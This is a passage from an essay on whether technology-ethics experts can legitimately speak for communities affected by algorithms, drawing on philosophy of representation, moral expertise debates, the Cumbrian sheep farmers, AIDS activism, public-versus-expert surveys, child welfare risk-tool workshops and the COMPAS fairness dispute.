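Salkin also sees good in the practice, because some groups have no elected politician willing to defend them. Her hardest example is people on American sex-offender registers. Residency rules can leave them with almost nowhere to live, and defending them could end a legislator's career. Unelected advocates can take up their cause. They can also tell scattered people that they share an interest, which matters when an algorithm has grouped people together without their knowledge.

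One danger she lists is displacement, in which an outsider fills a role that members of the group could have filled. George Monbiot accused the singer Bono of this, because world leaders treated him as a representative of poor Africans. Activists told Monbiot that Bono and others like him had taken up political space that Africans might otherwise have occupied. A group's own members can also do damage. The Southern Christian Leadership Conference, a leading civil rights organisation, concentrated on voting and equal treatment in public places, while many black sharecroppers could barely afford the bus fare.

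In her outline of *Speaking for Others*, Salkin argues that representatives of oppressed or marginalised groups must consult the people they represent, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. They must also use their influence against the oppression. These duties can conflict, for example when a hearing is tomorrow and consultation would take a month. Salkin thinks that people who never wanted the role may have to disown it if they have real influence. But this doesn't always work. Townsend and Lupin describe people whom others keep treating as spokespersons despite repeated protests, even though neither they nor the group accept the description.

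### Would it be better to say nothing?

A scrupulous expert might decide to speak only for herself. In the classic discussion of that choice, *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff contrasts two people who stepped back. Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author, had written semi-fictional first-person accounts of native women's lives. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, native writers asked her to move aside because her books were disempowering them, and she agreed. Alcoff's university had invited the other, a prominent theorist, to lecture on the politics of postmodernism. He announced that as a white man he couldn't speak for feminist and postcolonial perspectives, and lectured on architecture instead.

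Cameron made room for writers who had asked her to. The theorist left his audience, which included many women and people from oppressed groups, without the discussion they had come to hear. Alcoff argues that silence also has effects, because it leaves the prevailing account unchallenged. She suspects that people sometimes stay silent to avoid criticism. Speakers cannot easily avoid the problem by only describing others, because a description of people's situation usually includes some view of what they need.

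Even a speaker who has permission must interpret what the other person wants, as Alcoff's partner did when she asked him to speak for her in a hospital delivery room. Alcoff asks speakers to examine their urge to speak, to consider how their own position shapes what they say, to stay open to criticism, and above all to look at the effects their words go on to have.

Her best example of reducing the risk comes from Guatemala. Rigoberta Menchú, an Indigenous activist, learned Spanish so that her people would depend less on translators, some of whom the government or landowners had paid to mistranslate. Menchú's movement relied on spokespeople, but it also tried to train each activist in every necessary task, so that the death or betrayal of one person would do less harm.

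### Correct, disown, replace

These accounts suggest a practical test for anyone an audience treats as a group's voice. The test is whether the group's members can correct her in front of that audience, disown her so that the audience stops hearing her words as theirs, and replace her with someone they prefer. They can do none of this unless they find out what she has said.

A speaker must pass more of the test for some tasks than for others. Salkin argues that a representative has the moral power to make concessions for a group only if the group has authorised her. At the other extreme, a statistician doesn't need anyone's permission to publish an error rate.

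| What the expert does | What the group needs to be able to do |
|---|---|
| Reports a finding about the group | Read it and have someone else check it |
| Says what the group wants | Correct or disown her before the same audience |
| Accepts terms on the group's behalf | Choose her beforehand and replace her afterwards |

An academic who audits hiring software can properly report her findings, because other researchers can repeat her test, and a job applicant who distrusts her can look for one who will. But a legislator may also ask her whether applicants would be satisfied with the software if its error rates were equal across groups. If she says yes, she makes a concession on behalf of people who didn't choose her and probably won't hear her answer. She can instead say that she doesn't know, cite any survey evidence, and name people the legislator's committee should invite.

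Advocacy groups vary much more. When black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, boycotted the buses, a mass meeting in December 1955 voted to continue, and Martin Luther King Jr. negotiated as president of an association the boycotters had formed. They could refuse any deal by continuing the boycott. A tenants' union with annual elections passes the test in a similar way. A charity funded by foundation grants may know more about algorithms than the union does, but its trustees choose its director and its donors can close it. It can still campaign for tenants, but it should be slower than the union to tell a landlord what tenants will accept.

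A company ethics board usually has the weakest claim to speak for a community, because the company creates it and can dissolve it. Axon's board had advised against face recognition on body cameras, and in 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools anyway. Nine board members resigned, warning among other things that the accompanying surveillance would harm communities of colour, and the company paused the project. The members used their position well, but pupils and parents could not have corrected or replaced them if they had voted the other way.

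A serious objection to this test is that welfare claimants who have never met can't easily disown anyone, so a strict reading would silence advocates for the people who most need them. Salkin lists circumstances that favour an outsider, including a forum that shuts members out, an audience too prejudiced to believe them, and a risk that speaking will expose them to harm. A claimant who fears losing her benefits may be glad that a researcher testifies instead. On a better reading, a speaker who fails the test can still report harm and demand a hearing for the claimants, but she can't settle the matter for them.

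### Is there such a thing as moral expertise?

Tech-ethics experts could instead claim standing on the grounds that they know better than most people what is right, even if they don't know what a community wants. Several of the best-known British philosophers of the mid-twentieth century would have rejected that claim. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgements express attitudes and so can't be true or false. C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong.

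Peter Singer (1972) argued in *Moral Experts* that moral expertise seems possible. Caring about doing right, he wrote, is not enough when values conflict or society's rules may be mistaken. To decide well whether to eat meat, for example, a person has to find out how much animals suffer, how farmers rear and slaughter them, and what a vegetarian diet would do to human health and the food supply. She has to pick out what is relevant, combine it with her basic moral views, and allow for the chance that her liking for meat is biasing her. Singer thought someone with plenty of time and a good knowledge of moral arguments should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone with neither.

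*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries and found that the vast majority believed in moral expertise and thought philosophical training helps people acquire it, though they differed over what it consists of. Philosophers have a stake in the answer, however. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which they presented moral dilemmas swayed professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. This is evidence against Peter Singer's hope that training protects against bias, at least in quick judgements about invented cases. It is weaker evidence about judgements reached after months of work on a real case.

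The philosopher David Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects the usual objections that philosophers disagree too much to be moral experts and that nobody can reliably identify the experts among them. He doubts their expertise because he thinks moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already command. He also thinks philosophers shouldn't want the public to defer to them, because people ought to make their own moral decisions and because democracy matters.

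Singer himself gives another reason for caution in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (2015). He explains that much of his work exposes inconsistencies in people's beliefs. Most people think it would be very wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet they don't condemn people who decline to save a distant child's life at similar cost. Singer wants them to change their minds about the distant child, but he acknowledges that anyone willing to say it's acceptable to let the child in the pond drown can escape the argument.

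An ethicist might point out to a city council that it forbids the police to search people without suspicion, yet searches every claimant's records for signs of fraud. The council could stop searching every claimant's records, allow more police searches, or find a difference between the cases that she had missed. Her point is true and important, and it deserves careful consideration. But it doesn't settle which option the council should choose, and the choice will affect people who had no part in the conversation.

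Expertise alone doesn't give someone the authority to decide for others, even if she always chooses correctly. The philosopher David Estlund calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy. A surgeon, for example, knows far more than her patient about the operation but still needs consent. Judges and drug regulators do have binding authority, but it comes from laws that appoint them, limit their powers and let others review their decisions. A legislature could give an AI ethics panel authority of that kind, but it would come from the legislature rather than from the panel's expertise.

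This leaves experts free to contradict a community when they speak for themselves. If most residents of a district want cameras that misidentify their immigrant neighbours, a researcher should point out the errors. Salkin agrees that experts can know things that the people they represent don't, and that they can use this knowledge without demeaning anyone. She makes an exception for groups whose oppressors claimed that the group couldn't govern itself. An outsider who speaks for such a group should defer to it unless the group has authorised her and she stays in conversation with its members. This exception clearly covers colonised peoples, but it less clearly covers everyone who applies for a bank loan.

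### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

The sociologist Brian Wynne made famous a case in which scientists overlooked the expertise of the people affected, sheep farmers in Cumbria, north-west England. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the Cumbrian hills. That June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there, expecting the ban to last about three weeks. The prediction assumed the caesium would behave as it does in clay soils, which lock it in. In the acid peat of the hills, it stayed available to plants, and the sheep kept eating it. Some Cumbrian farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

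Wynne interviewed the farmers and published his best-known account, *Misunderstood Misunderstanding*, in 1992. The officials who advised the farmers knew little about hill farming. They suggested feeding the sheep straw, which the farmers said sheep wouldn't eat, and keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, which the farms needed for winter. Scientists also fenced sheep into plots spread with a clay mineral to test whether it would bind the caesium. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hillsides would lose condition in pens and spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason, but according to Wynne they never acknowledged the farmers' criticism.

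The farmers also suspected that some of the contamination came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists at first assured them that the caesium had Chernobyl's signature, but later attributed only about half of it to Chernobyl and the rest to weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers still needed someone who could measure the caesium, because they couldn't have done it themselves.

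Two other sociologists, Harry Collins and Robert Evans, thought people were drawing too broad a lesson from cases like this. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), they distinguished contributory expertise, which lets someone do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which lets someone discuss it competently with those who do. On their reading, the farmers had contributory expertise in sheep and hills. They were specialists without certificates, so the case supports recognising the right experts but gives little support to letting the general public settle technical questions. Such knowledge is often hard to write down. *Rethinking Moral Expertise* (Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley, 2014) bases a similar account of moral expertise on tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state fully.

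Wynne replied in 2003 that Collins and Evans took for granted what the question was. The scientists were asking how caesium moves through soil, while the farmers were also asking whether they could believe institutions that had kept quiet about Sellafield. Wynne seems right, and his position is compatible with theirs. Claimants may know why a fraud score gets cases wrong, for instance that casual workers' incomes jump from week to week. That is a reason to consult them as experts. A claimant who knows nothing useful about the score still has a reason to want a say in it, because the city is scoring her.

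### The AIDS activists who became experts

In the late 1980s, members of the American AIDS protest movement ACT UP taught themselves virology, immunology and the design of drug trials, as the sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996). Few of the leading treatment activists had scientific training. The activists objected to trials that gave dying people placebos, and to rules that excluded patients who took other medicines. They argued that such trials were bad science as well as cruel, because desperate patients would share their pills or secretly take other drugs.

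Researchers began to listen to AIDS activists, partly because the activists' arguments were good and partly because trials needed patients to enrol and follow the rules. By the early 1990s, activists were voting members of committees in the government's main AIDS trials network. They had gained what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, and on some points of trial design they were contributing to the science.

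The treatment specialists' success caused conflict within the movement. Many of them were well-educated white men, and other members, including women and people of colour, complained that the specialists were growing closer to the scientists than to the movement. Some activists now used technical language that others couldn't follow. In 1992 a group of specialists left ACT UP's New York chapter and formed the Treatment Action Group, which people could join only by invitation.

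Two years later the new group asked the Food and Drug Administration not to rush approval of saquinavir, an early drug in a promising class. It wanted a large trial first to learn whether the drug helped people live longer. Other AIDS organisations were furious, since activists had spent years fighting for faster access. The specialists had a respectable scientific reason, and many of them had HIV themselves. A person can share a community's illness, know the science and care about the outcome, and still reach a conclusion that much of the community rejects.

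Inside ACT UP, members could argue with the specialists at open weekly meetings, but they had no such check on the Treatment Action Group, which was invitation-only. Saquinavir's other supporters, however, had their own organisations and wrote to the same agency, so officials could see that patients disagreed. The Treatment Action Group could therefore be wrong, or at odds with other patients, without silencing anyone. Its letter would have been far more troubling if officials had met no other AIDS group.

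### Who gets into the room?

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò explains in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* how deferring to members of the affected group, a common answer to displacement, can go wrong. A journalist offered to hand him a story because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". Táíwò is black, but he was also a professor, and his parents had entered the United States under rules that favoured skilled workers. He hadn't grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she wanted to write about. He thought that if he had, the two of them probably wouldn't have been on the phone.

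Táíwò argues that schools, immigration laws and prisons help to determine who reaches the rooms where people make decisions, so those who arrive tend to differ from the people they supposedly represent. Deferring to them can produce what he calls elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources. It also lets everyone else in the room avoid responsibility. But he grants that deference often improves on what came before, and that the person deferred to may well know more than the others present.

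Tech ethics is exposed to this problem because many of the researchers in Laufer and colleagues' survey counted themselves as marginalised or disadvantaged. A black computer scientist may notice failures in face-recognition software that her colleagues miss, but she doesn't necessarily know what people in jail awaiting trial think about risk scores. If her colleagues treat her as speaking for those people, they give her a role she may not have wanted, and she has the same duties as any other informal representative.

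Táíwò would rather build new institutions than argue about how people should behave in existing ones. His example is Flint, Michigan, where the city changed its water source in 2014 and residents soon complained of discoloured, foul-smelling water. The state's environmental agency insisted that the water was safe, and produced a report that put lead levels within the legal limit by leaving out two contaminated samples. Residents recruited scientists with laboratories, handed out sampling kits to their neighbours and proved the agency wrong. Years of further campaigning led to the replacement of lead pipes and a $600 million settlement with the state. The scientists supplied expertise that residents couldn't do without, and they worked on the question that residents had asked.

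Flint was in one way an easy case, because everyone wanted the lead out of the water and laboratory tests could show whether it was gone. In a city that uses a fraud score, claimants might disagree about whether the score should be repaired or scrapped, and specialists who join them would have to let them debate that first.

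## Do experts and affected people want different things?

In Flint, the scientists and the residents wanted the same thing, so it mattered fairly little which of them presented the lead test results to state officials. If ethics experts and the people they speak for usually agreed, displacement would be a smaller problem. A welfare claimant would still have no say over her score, but the experts would at least be asking for what she wants.

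Nobody seems to have tested this directly. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, found little work that compares experts with the public, and the experts in such studies are often teachers or doctors. The nearest evidence comes from surveys that compare the general public with people who work in AI, and from workshops with people affected by a tool.

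### Which values people put first

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) surveyed three American groups: 743 people matched to the US census, 755 crowdworkers (who do small online tasks for pay, such as labelling AI training data) and 175 AI practitioners. Removing participants who failed more than one attention check left 516, 607 and 140.

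Everyone read plain definitions of twelve values for AI systems and chose the five most important. They then read about particular systems, such as one that a bank uses to reject loan applicants, and rated how much values like privacy mattered in each. Finally, they advised developers who had to put one value ahead of another.

In the census group, 76% put safety in their top five, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. They also rated most of the values as slightly less important in the particular cases. After the researchers adjusted for politics, gender and other characteristics, the differences were less than half a point on a five-point scale.

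Practitioners ranked fairness higher than the public did, which fits the research field, whose early papers dealt mostly with fairness. It is less clear whether people who suffer unfair treatment share this priority. Participants who reported discrimination were no more likely than others to rate fairness highly or to choose it over performance, though they did choose it over privacy more often. Political leaning was a better predictor. Liberals were 15.5% more likely than conservatives to choose fairness over performance, and 52% of the practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the census group. Jakesch and colleagues attribute about 27% of the difference between practitioners' and the public's views of fairness to political leaning. Most respondents to the small survey of FAccT researchers were also liberal, so ethics experts may differ from the public for the same reason.

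Of the 175 practitioners, 156 answered an open call on Twitter, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI ethics probably care more about fairness than their colleagues do. The definitions also overlapped. Developers of a "safe" system were supposed to guard against emotional, psychological and physical harm, so a woman whom a bank turns away because of her race might call that a safety failure. The three groups also agreed on a good deal, including putting privacy ahead of performance and safety ahead of autonomy.

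Participants also generally favoured performance over fairness in medical diagnosis and film recommendations, but fairness in lending and advertising. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview study that builds on this survey, criticises it for recording people's choices without their reasoning. For example, someone may put performance first in medical diagnosis because they think a missed diagnosis is the worst unfairness.

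Survey participants could not say whether the bank should use the system. Each case began with an organisation already using one, and the twelve values came mostly from published ethics guidelines. The researchers did not explore what other values people might have added. Like the mothers in Arnstein's account who asked for playgrounds, participants chose among the options they were given.

### Hopes and worries about AI

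The best-known comparison of expert and public views covers attitudes to AI in general. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*.

| View | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
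| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 57% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

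These experts are AI specialists, not ethicists. Pew Research Center, which ran the study, drew them from authors and speakers at 21 conferences. These included FAccT but also summits on AI hardware and AI in finance, and the headline figures combine everyone's answers. Pew invited 7,933 people, of whom roughly one in eight took part, and it warns that the results represent only those who did.

The widest gaps in the table concern what AI will do, and the narrowest concern bias, control and trust in companies. Time and evidence could settle a dispute about what AI will do to jobs. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), another comparison of the public with practitioners, contrasts such questions with subjective ones, on which people are less likely to change their minds. Pew's experts and the public gave similar answers to the questions closest to tech ethics. But people can want more control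 over AI for different purposes, and Pew did not ask either group whether a city should score its welfare claimants.

Experts also disagreed with one another. Among male experts, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of female experts. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in business. An official could therefore hear very different views depending on which experts she invites.

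Newer publications have not changed this picture much, partly because they rely on data of the same age. Rossi (2026) notes in *When experts and the public see AI differently* that Stanford's 2026 AI Index reuses the Pew survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey of 4,260 AI researchers, also conducted in 2024, and compares it with British public surveys from 2023. Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Yet both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

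O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Of 3,718 answers, 4.5% concerned bias and 0.1%, or about four, concerned the lack of public involvement in governing AI, which is the central complaint in the argument about displacement. Researchers could name only one worry, so they may still care about others.

### What families and workers said about child welfare tools

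People affected by a particular tool may see it quite differently from a national sample. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from American child welfare agencies, which decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020) cites an estimate that 37.4% of American children experience an investigation by age 18. Some agencies now use predictive risk models, which find patterns in government records and give staff a score meant to indicate the chance of abuse or neglect.

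*Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) describes workshops that researchers and the design group Toi Āria held in 2018 with 83 people, including families, agency employees and service providers. It reports that participants were uncomfortable with algorithms largely because they distrusted the existing system. The researchers recommended greater transparency and better communication.

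Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, thought those workshops had asked questions that were too narrow. The earlier team had worked with an agency and asked about specific design choices, while Stapleton's team worked independently of any agency and asked whether the tools should be used at all. Alexandra Chouldechova co-wrote both papers, so the contrast is not simply between two camps of researchers.

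Stapleton's team held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly child welfare workers and parents whom agencies had investigated, with some people in both groups. The team explained how the predictive models work, discussed their pros and cons, and asked for ideas to change the models or the child welfare system. In a survey, 19 of 32 participants disagreed that predictive tools would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Twenty-six did not trust the system to make unbiased decisions, and one did.

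One mother had called a domestic violence hotline for help, but an agency investigated her and removed her child. She expected that with a risk score, parents would have to fight a computer as well as an agency. Others feared that risk-scoring models would bring more surveillance to poor, Black and Latino families without more support.

Many participants proposed changes that need no prediction tool. They wanted agencies to train staff better and give them fewer cases, legislators to change the laws on reporting and removal, and governments to give money directly to families. Stapleton and colleagues give no overall total, but they attribute at least one of these proposals to at least 22 of the 35 participants. Not all 22 opposed the tools, since a person can want both smaller caseloads and a risk score.

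Several participants also wanted to use data to evaluate the agencies, including their caseworkers, foster homes and services. One woman with 31 years in the system said that if a family had six past cases, the agency had failed to help it six times. Two others suggested software that would advise teachers and doctors when *not* to report a family.

Participants disagreed with some experts about whether the models should use demographic information. They wanted the models to ignore it, along with postcodes, because it seemed unfair to judge a parent by her neighbours. Some fairness researchers recommend using it to reduce disparities between groups. The researchers may be right about the statistics, but a parent could understand their argument and still object to a score that takes her background into account.

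### Why someone might distrust a tool that experts trust

When experts call an AI system trustworthy, they usually mean that it meets certain standards, such as fairness and transparency. Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues argue in *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance* (2023) that this leaves out part of what trust involves. They use the philosopher Annette Baier's definition, in which trusting someone means accepting vulnerability to them. Whether it is wise to trust depends on what a person could lose as well as how reliable the other party is.

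A city's fraud score might wrongly flag one person in a hundred. A man with savings might lose an afternoon finding his bank statements, but a woman without savings might miss her rent if the city stops her payments while it investigates. Even if they agreed about the error rate, it could be reasonable for him to accept the score and for her to refuse it.

Knowles and colleagues argue that people harmed by police forces and welfare offices have good reason to distrust the AI those institutions adopt. They think the expert groups that write principles for trustworthy AI see AI's benefits clearly but know its harms mainly in the abstract.

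On this argument, a claimant might reasonably demand more evidence than an auditor does, but she would not necessarily be better off without the tool. That depends on what would replace it. If human inspectors wrongly flag three people in a hundred, the woman without savings has more to fear from them than from the score. She may also have good reason to distrust the inspectors. Knowles and colleagues say the rewards of trusting AI should exceed the risks for the most disadvantaged people, which is a demanding but sensible standard. Experts are still needed to measure those rewards and risks.

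### Disagreement within communities

Four participants in the child welfare workshops saw some good in the tools. One, who licensed facilities for a government department and had been the subject of an investigation, thought that models with the right data might reduce individual bias while larger reforms took time. The other three made similar points, including an administrator who had also been investigated by an agency. All four worked in or around child welfare, so they may not have seen the tools as most parents would. But an expert who told legislators that affected people reject prediction would be leaving out their views.

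Participants also disagreed about whether to abolish the child welfare system itself. In one workshop, all four participants were child welfare workers, and all thought abolishing it would be best. Several parents who were very critical of the system wanted to shrink and reform it instead. Two of the four workers would have kept the tools even after abolishing the system, and one parent wanted to reform the system but abolish the tools.

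Children's perspectives were almost absent, because the researchers excluded anyone under 18 and the participants included only one former foster child and one adoptee. A child in danger at home may want an investigation even if her parents fear one, and a group recruited partly through a parents' organisation is unlikely to speak for her. It is also unclear which claimants the Amsterdam panel spoke for when it objected to a welfare algorithm.

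### How wording and discussion change the answers

In slides on the 2018 workshops, Chouldechova reports that participants approved of offering young mothers home visits. They saw the offer as a threat when a mother was also told that mothers like her had a one in five chance of having their child removed, and as a bigger threat when the figure was four in five. They wholly opposed any mention of a statistical tool. An agency and a campaigner could therefore truthfully report opposite views from the same families if only the campaigner had mentioned the tool.

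Discussion may also change people's answers. Stapleton and colleagues write that their workshops barely changed participants' views, and most participants agreed. But their appendix says that 19 people moved from neutral to disagreement on whether predictive tools would improve outcomes. If that figure is right, everyone who ended up disagreeing had started out neutral. The figure may be a mistake, or people may have formed an opinion once someone explained the tools to them. The researchers tried to avoid influencing participants, but a 90-minute conversation with critical caseworkers and parents could easily do so. Civic assemblies, whose members hear from several experts before making recommendations, face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

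An opinion that changes after discussion may be better informed than the first one. But because opinions can change this way, an expert who reports what a community wants should also report what its members had heard and how they were asked.

### What a direct comparison would need

Workshops are good at finding reasons and proposals that researchers had not thought of, but poor at showing how common a view is. The 32 people who answered Stapleton's survey were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the share of all such people who disagreed could plausibly have been anywhere from about 42% to 76%. The team recruited participants through its own contacts and a parents' organisation that trains advocates, and people who distrust the system may have been keener to join. Participants in later workshops could also read comments from earlier ones, so their answers were not fully independent.

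A better study would start with one tool in one place, such as a city's fraud score. Researchers would ask the same questions of ethics experts and a random sample of the people the city scores. With about 400 people in each group, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points. They would first ask an open question about what the city should do, then whether it should use the score at all, and then about error rates and appeals.

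The researchers could test how much the answers depend on presentation by describing the score differently to two random halves of each group. They could also give some participants a balanced briefing and time for discussion, then ask them again. Claimants would need assurance that the city would never see their individual answers, or those with the most to fear might not reply.

The experts should also predict how claimants will answer. An expert who disagrees with claimants but predicts their views accurately can still report those views honestly to a council. An expert who predicts their views badly may misrepresent them without knowing it, even if she shares the claimants' goals.

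## How does expert framing shape what gets decided?

Framing is the choice of which question to ask, and it limits what can count as an answer. If a city council asks people only how many mistakes its fraud score should be allowed to make, it won't find out whether they want the score.

Critics of tech ethics describe a typical sequence. Someone names a harm, such as people being jailed before trial because a computer rated them dangerous. Researchers restate the harm as a defect they can measure, perhaps a higher error rate for black defendants. Engineers reduce the error rate, or an auditor reports that it is acceptable. Officials then treat the tool as approved, and anyone who still objects appears to be complaining about a problem experts have already fixed.

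American pretrial risk scores are a good case for studying this sequence because researchers, campaigners and court reformers argued over them in public for years. Many reformers had welcomed the scores as a replacement for money bail, which keeps poor defendants in jail because they can't pay.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published "Machine Bias", an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges over the next two years. Among those not charged again, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants.

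Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied in July that a high score meant much the same thing whatever a defendant's race, because similar shares of high-scoring black and white defendants went on to reoffend. ProPublica had instead looked at the defendants who did not reoffend and asked how many of them the tool had flagged.

### Why no repair could satisfy both sides

An invented example shows why a tool can do well on Northpointe's measure and badly on ProPublica's. Two groups of 100 defendants reoffend at different rates, and the tool identifies 60% of the reoffenders in each.

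| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 30 | 12 |
| Non-reoffenders the tool flags | 20 | 8 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders the tool flags | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

If 60% of flagged people reoffend, the tool wrongly flags two people for every three it flags correctly. One group has more reoffenders and fewer non-reoffenders than the other. The tool correctly flags more people in that group, so it also wrongly flags more, and those errors fall on fewer non-reoffenders. A non-reoffender in that group is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the other group.

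Suppose engineers cut the first group's wrong flags from 20 to 5, so that only 10% of its non-reoffenders are flagged, and the tool still catches 30 reoffenders. Then 30 of the 35 people flagged in that group, or 86%, reoffend, so a flag indicates a different likelihood of reoffending in each group. The engineers could instead require that, in both groups, 60% of flagged people reoffend and 10% of non-reoffenders are flagged. But with only five wrong flags in the first group, the tool could make only seven or eight right ones, so it would catch about 15% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 60% of the second's.

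The general rule is short. Let *r* be a group's reoffending rate, *c* the share of reoffenders the tool catches, and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders who get a wrong flag is then

*c* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *r*/(1 − *r*).

This gives 0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.5/0.5, or 40%, for the first group and 0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.2/0.8, or 10%, for the second. If *c* and *v* are the same for both groups but *r* differs, the wrong-flag rates must differ too, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or never catches anyone. Alexandra Chouldechova, who later co-wrote the child welfare studies, published this relationship in 2017.

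So someone has to decide which kind of equality to give up, as Amsterdam did when it chose a fairness measure for its welfare algorithm. Statistics can describe the options, but choosing between them means deciding who should bear the mistakes. The reoffending rates also usually come from arrests or charges, so heavier policing of the first group would raise its recorded rate.

Both measures leave open whether a judge should detain anyone because of a prediction. The tool flags 70 of the 200 defendants, and 28 of those 70 would not have reoffended. Changing the balance between the groups would change who is wrongly flagged, and perhaps how many, but a judge who detains everyone flagged will still jail some people who would not have reoffended. The other 42 would have reoffended but haven't yet, and they are still awaiting trial on their original charges. Some legal scholars object to detaining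 even these people, because it treats them as hazards rather than as people who can choose how to act. Others would point to the future victims. The US Supreme Court accepted some detention of dangerous defendants in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), but that ruling doesn't require courts to use a score.

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) argues that the dilemma looks inescapable because researchers study the moment of decision in isolation. If a flag led to a free bus ticket to court and a text reminder, a wrong flag would do a defendant almost no harm, and the difference between 40% and 10% would matter much less.

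### How discrimination became the main question

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, co-wrote a well-known textbook on fairness in machine learning. He now calls the work "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether it would have been just to use COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial gap. People could still object to jailing anyone on a prediction, to scores that defendants can't easily challenge, or to the burden on neighbourhoods that already have many residents in prison. He complains that although such questions exist in the research, discrimination came to dominate it.

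Narayanan thinks the discrimination frame prevailed because it suited several groups at once. Computer scientists got a clean mathematical problem, legal scholars got new puzzles under established law, and journalists got a story that readers grasped immediately. Civil rights groups could use it to draw attention to old inequalities, partly because bias in one central algorithm is easier to measure than bias spread across many human decisions. Academics later argued about whether unequal error rates even mattered, but he says their debate made little difference to the public.

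Some advocates also hoped that technical language would get them past the usual stalemate over redistribution. Narayanan calls this hope a mirage. In 2016 reporters found that white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency. Researchers can write fairness definitions that require almost any degree of correction, but no definition settles how much of the country's racial history Amazon should have to make up for. Narayanan thinks that question should be decided through democratic politics.

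Companies found bias tests less threatening than calls for systemic reform. Narayanan's best example is hiring software. Critics warned that the software might discriminate, auditing for bias became standard practice, and vendors now advertise their audits. Yet he knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, a tool that assesses video interviews, it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses.

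He thinks such tools demean applicants, who have to perform for a machine and guess what will get a good result. Employers use them mostly for low-paid jobs, such as shop and call-centre work. The usual fairness definitions don't capture this, because they apply to one tool at a time and compare the people it is used on.

Narayanan is a former insider in the movement he describes, and he admits that he generalizes broadly. He doesn't count papers or interview the people whose motives he describes. Still, his account fits the rough count by Laufer and colleagues, in which fairness was easily the most common topic. His history also complicates the charge of technocracy, since civil rights groups and journalists helped to frame the problem as discrimination. Bias tests have also sometimes ended a tool's use. Amazon, for example, scrapped a program for screening CVs after finding that it was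 biased by gender.

He would instead ask how to design "algorithmic bureaucracies", whole institutions in which people and software make decisions together. A claimant might notice that this question, too, assumes an algorithm will be used. But some of the work he recommends addresses whether to use one at all. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various lengths of time in jail. From the answers, they concluded that even a short detention does such grave harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. Their conclusion depends on how well people can imagine jail, but it shows that quantitative research can go beyond error rates and measure harms that the fairness debate left out.

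### What the civil rights coalition asked for

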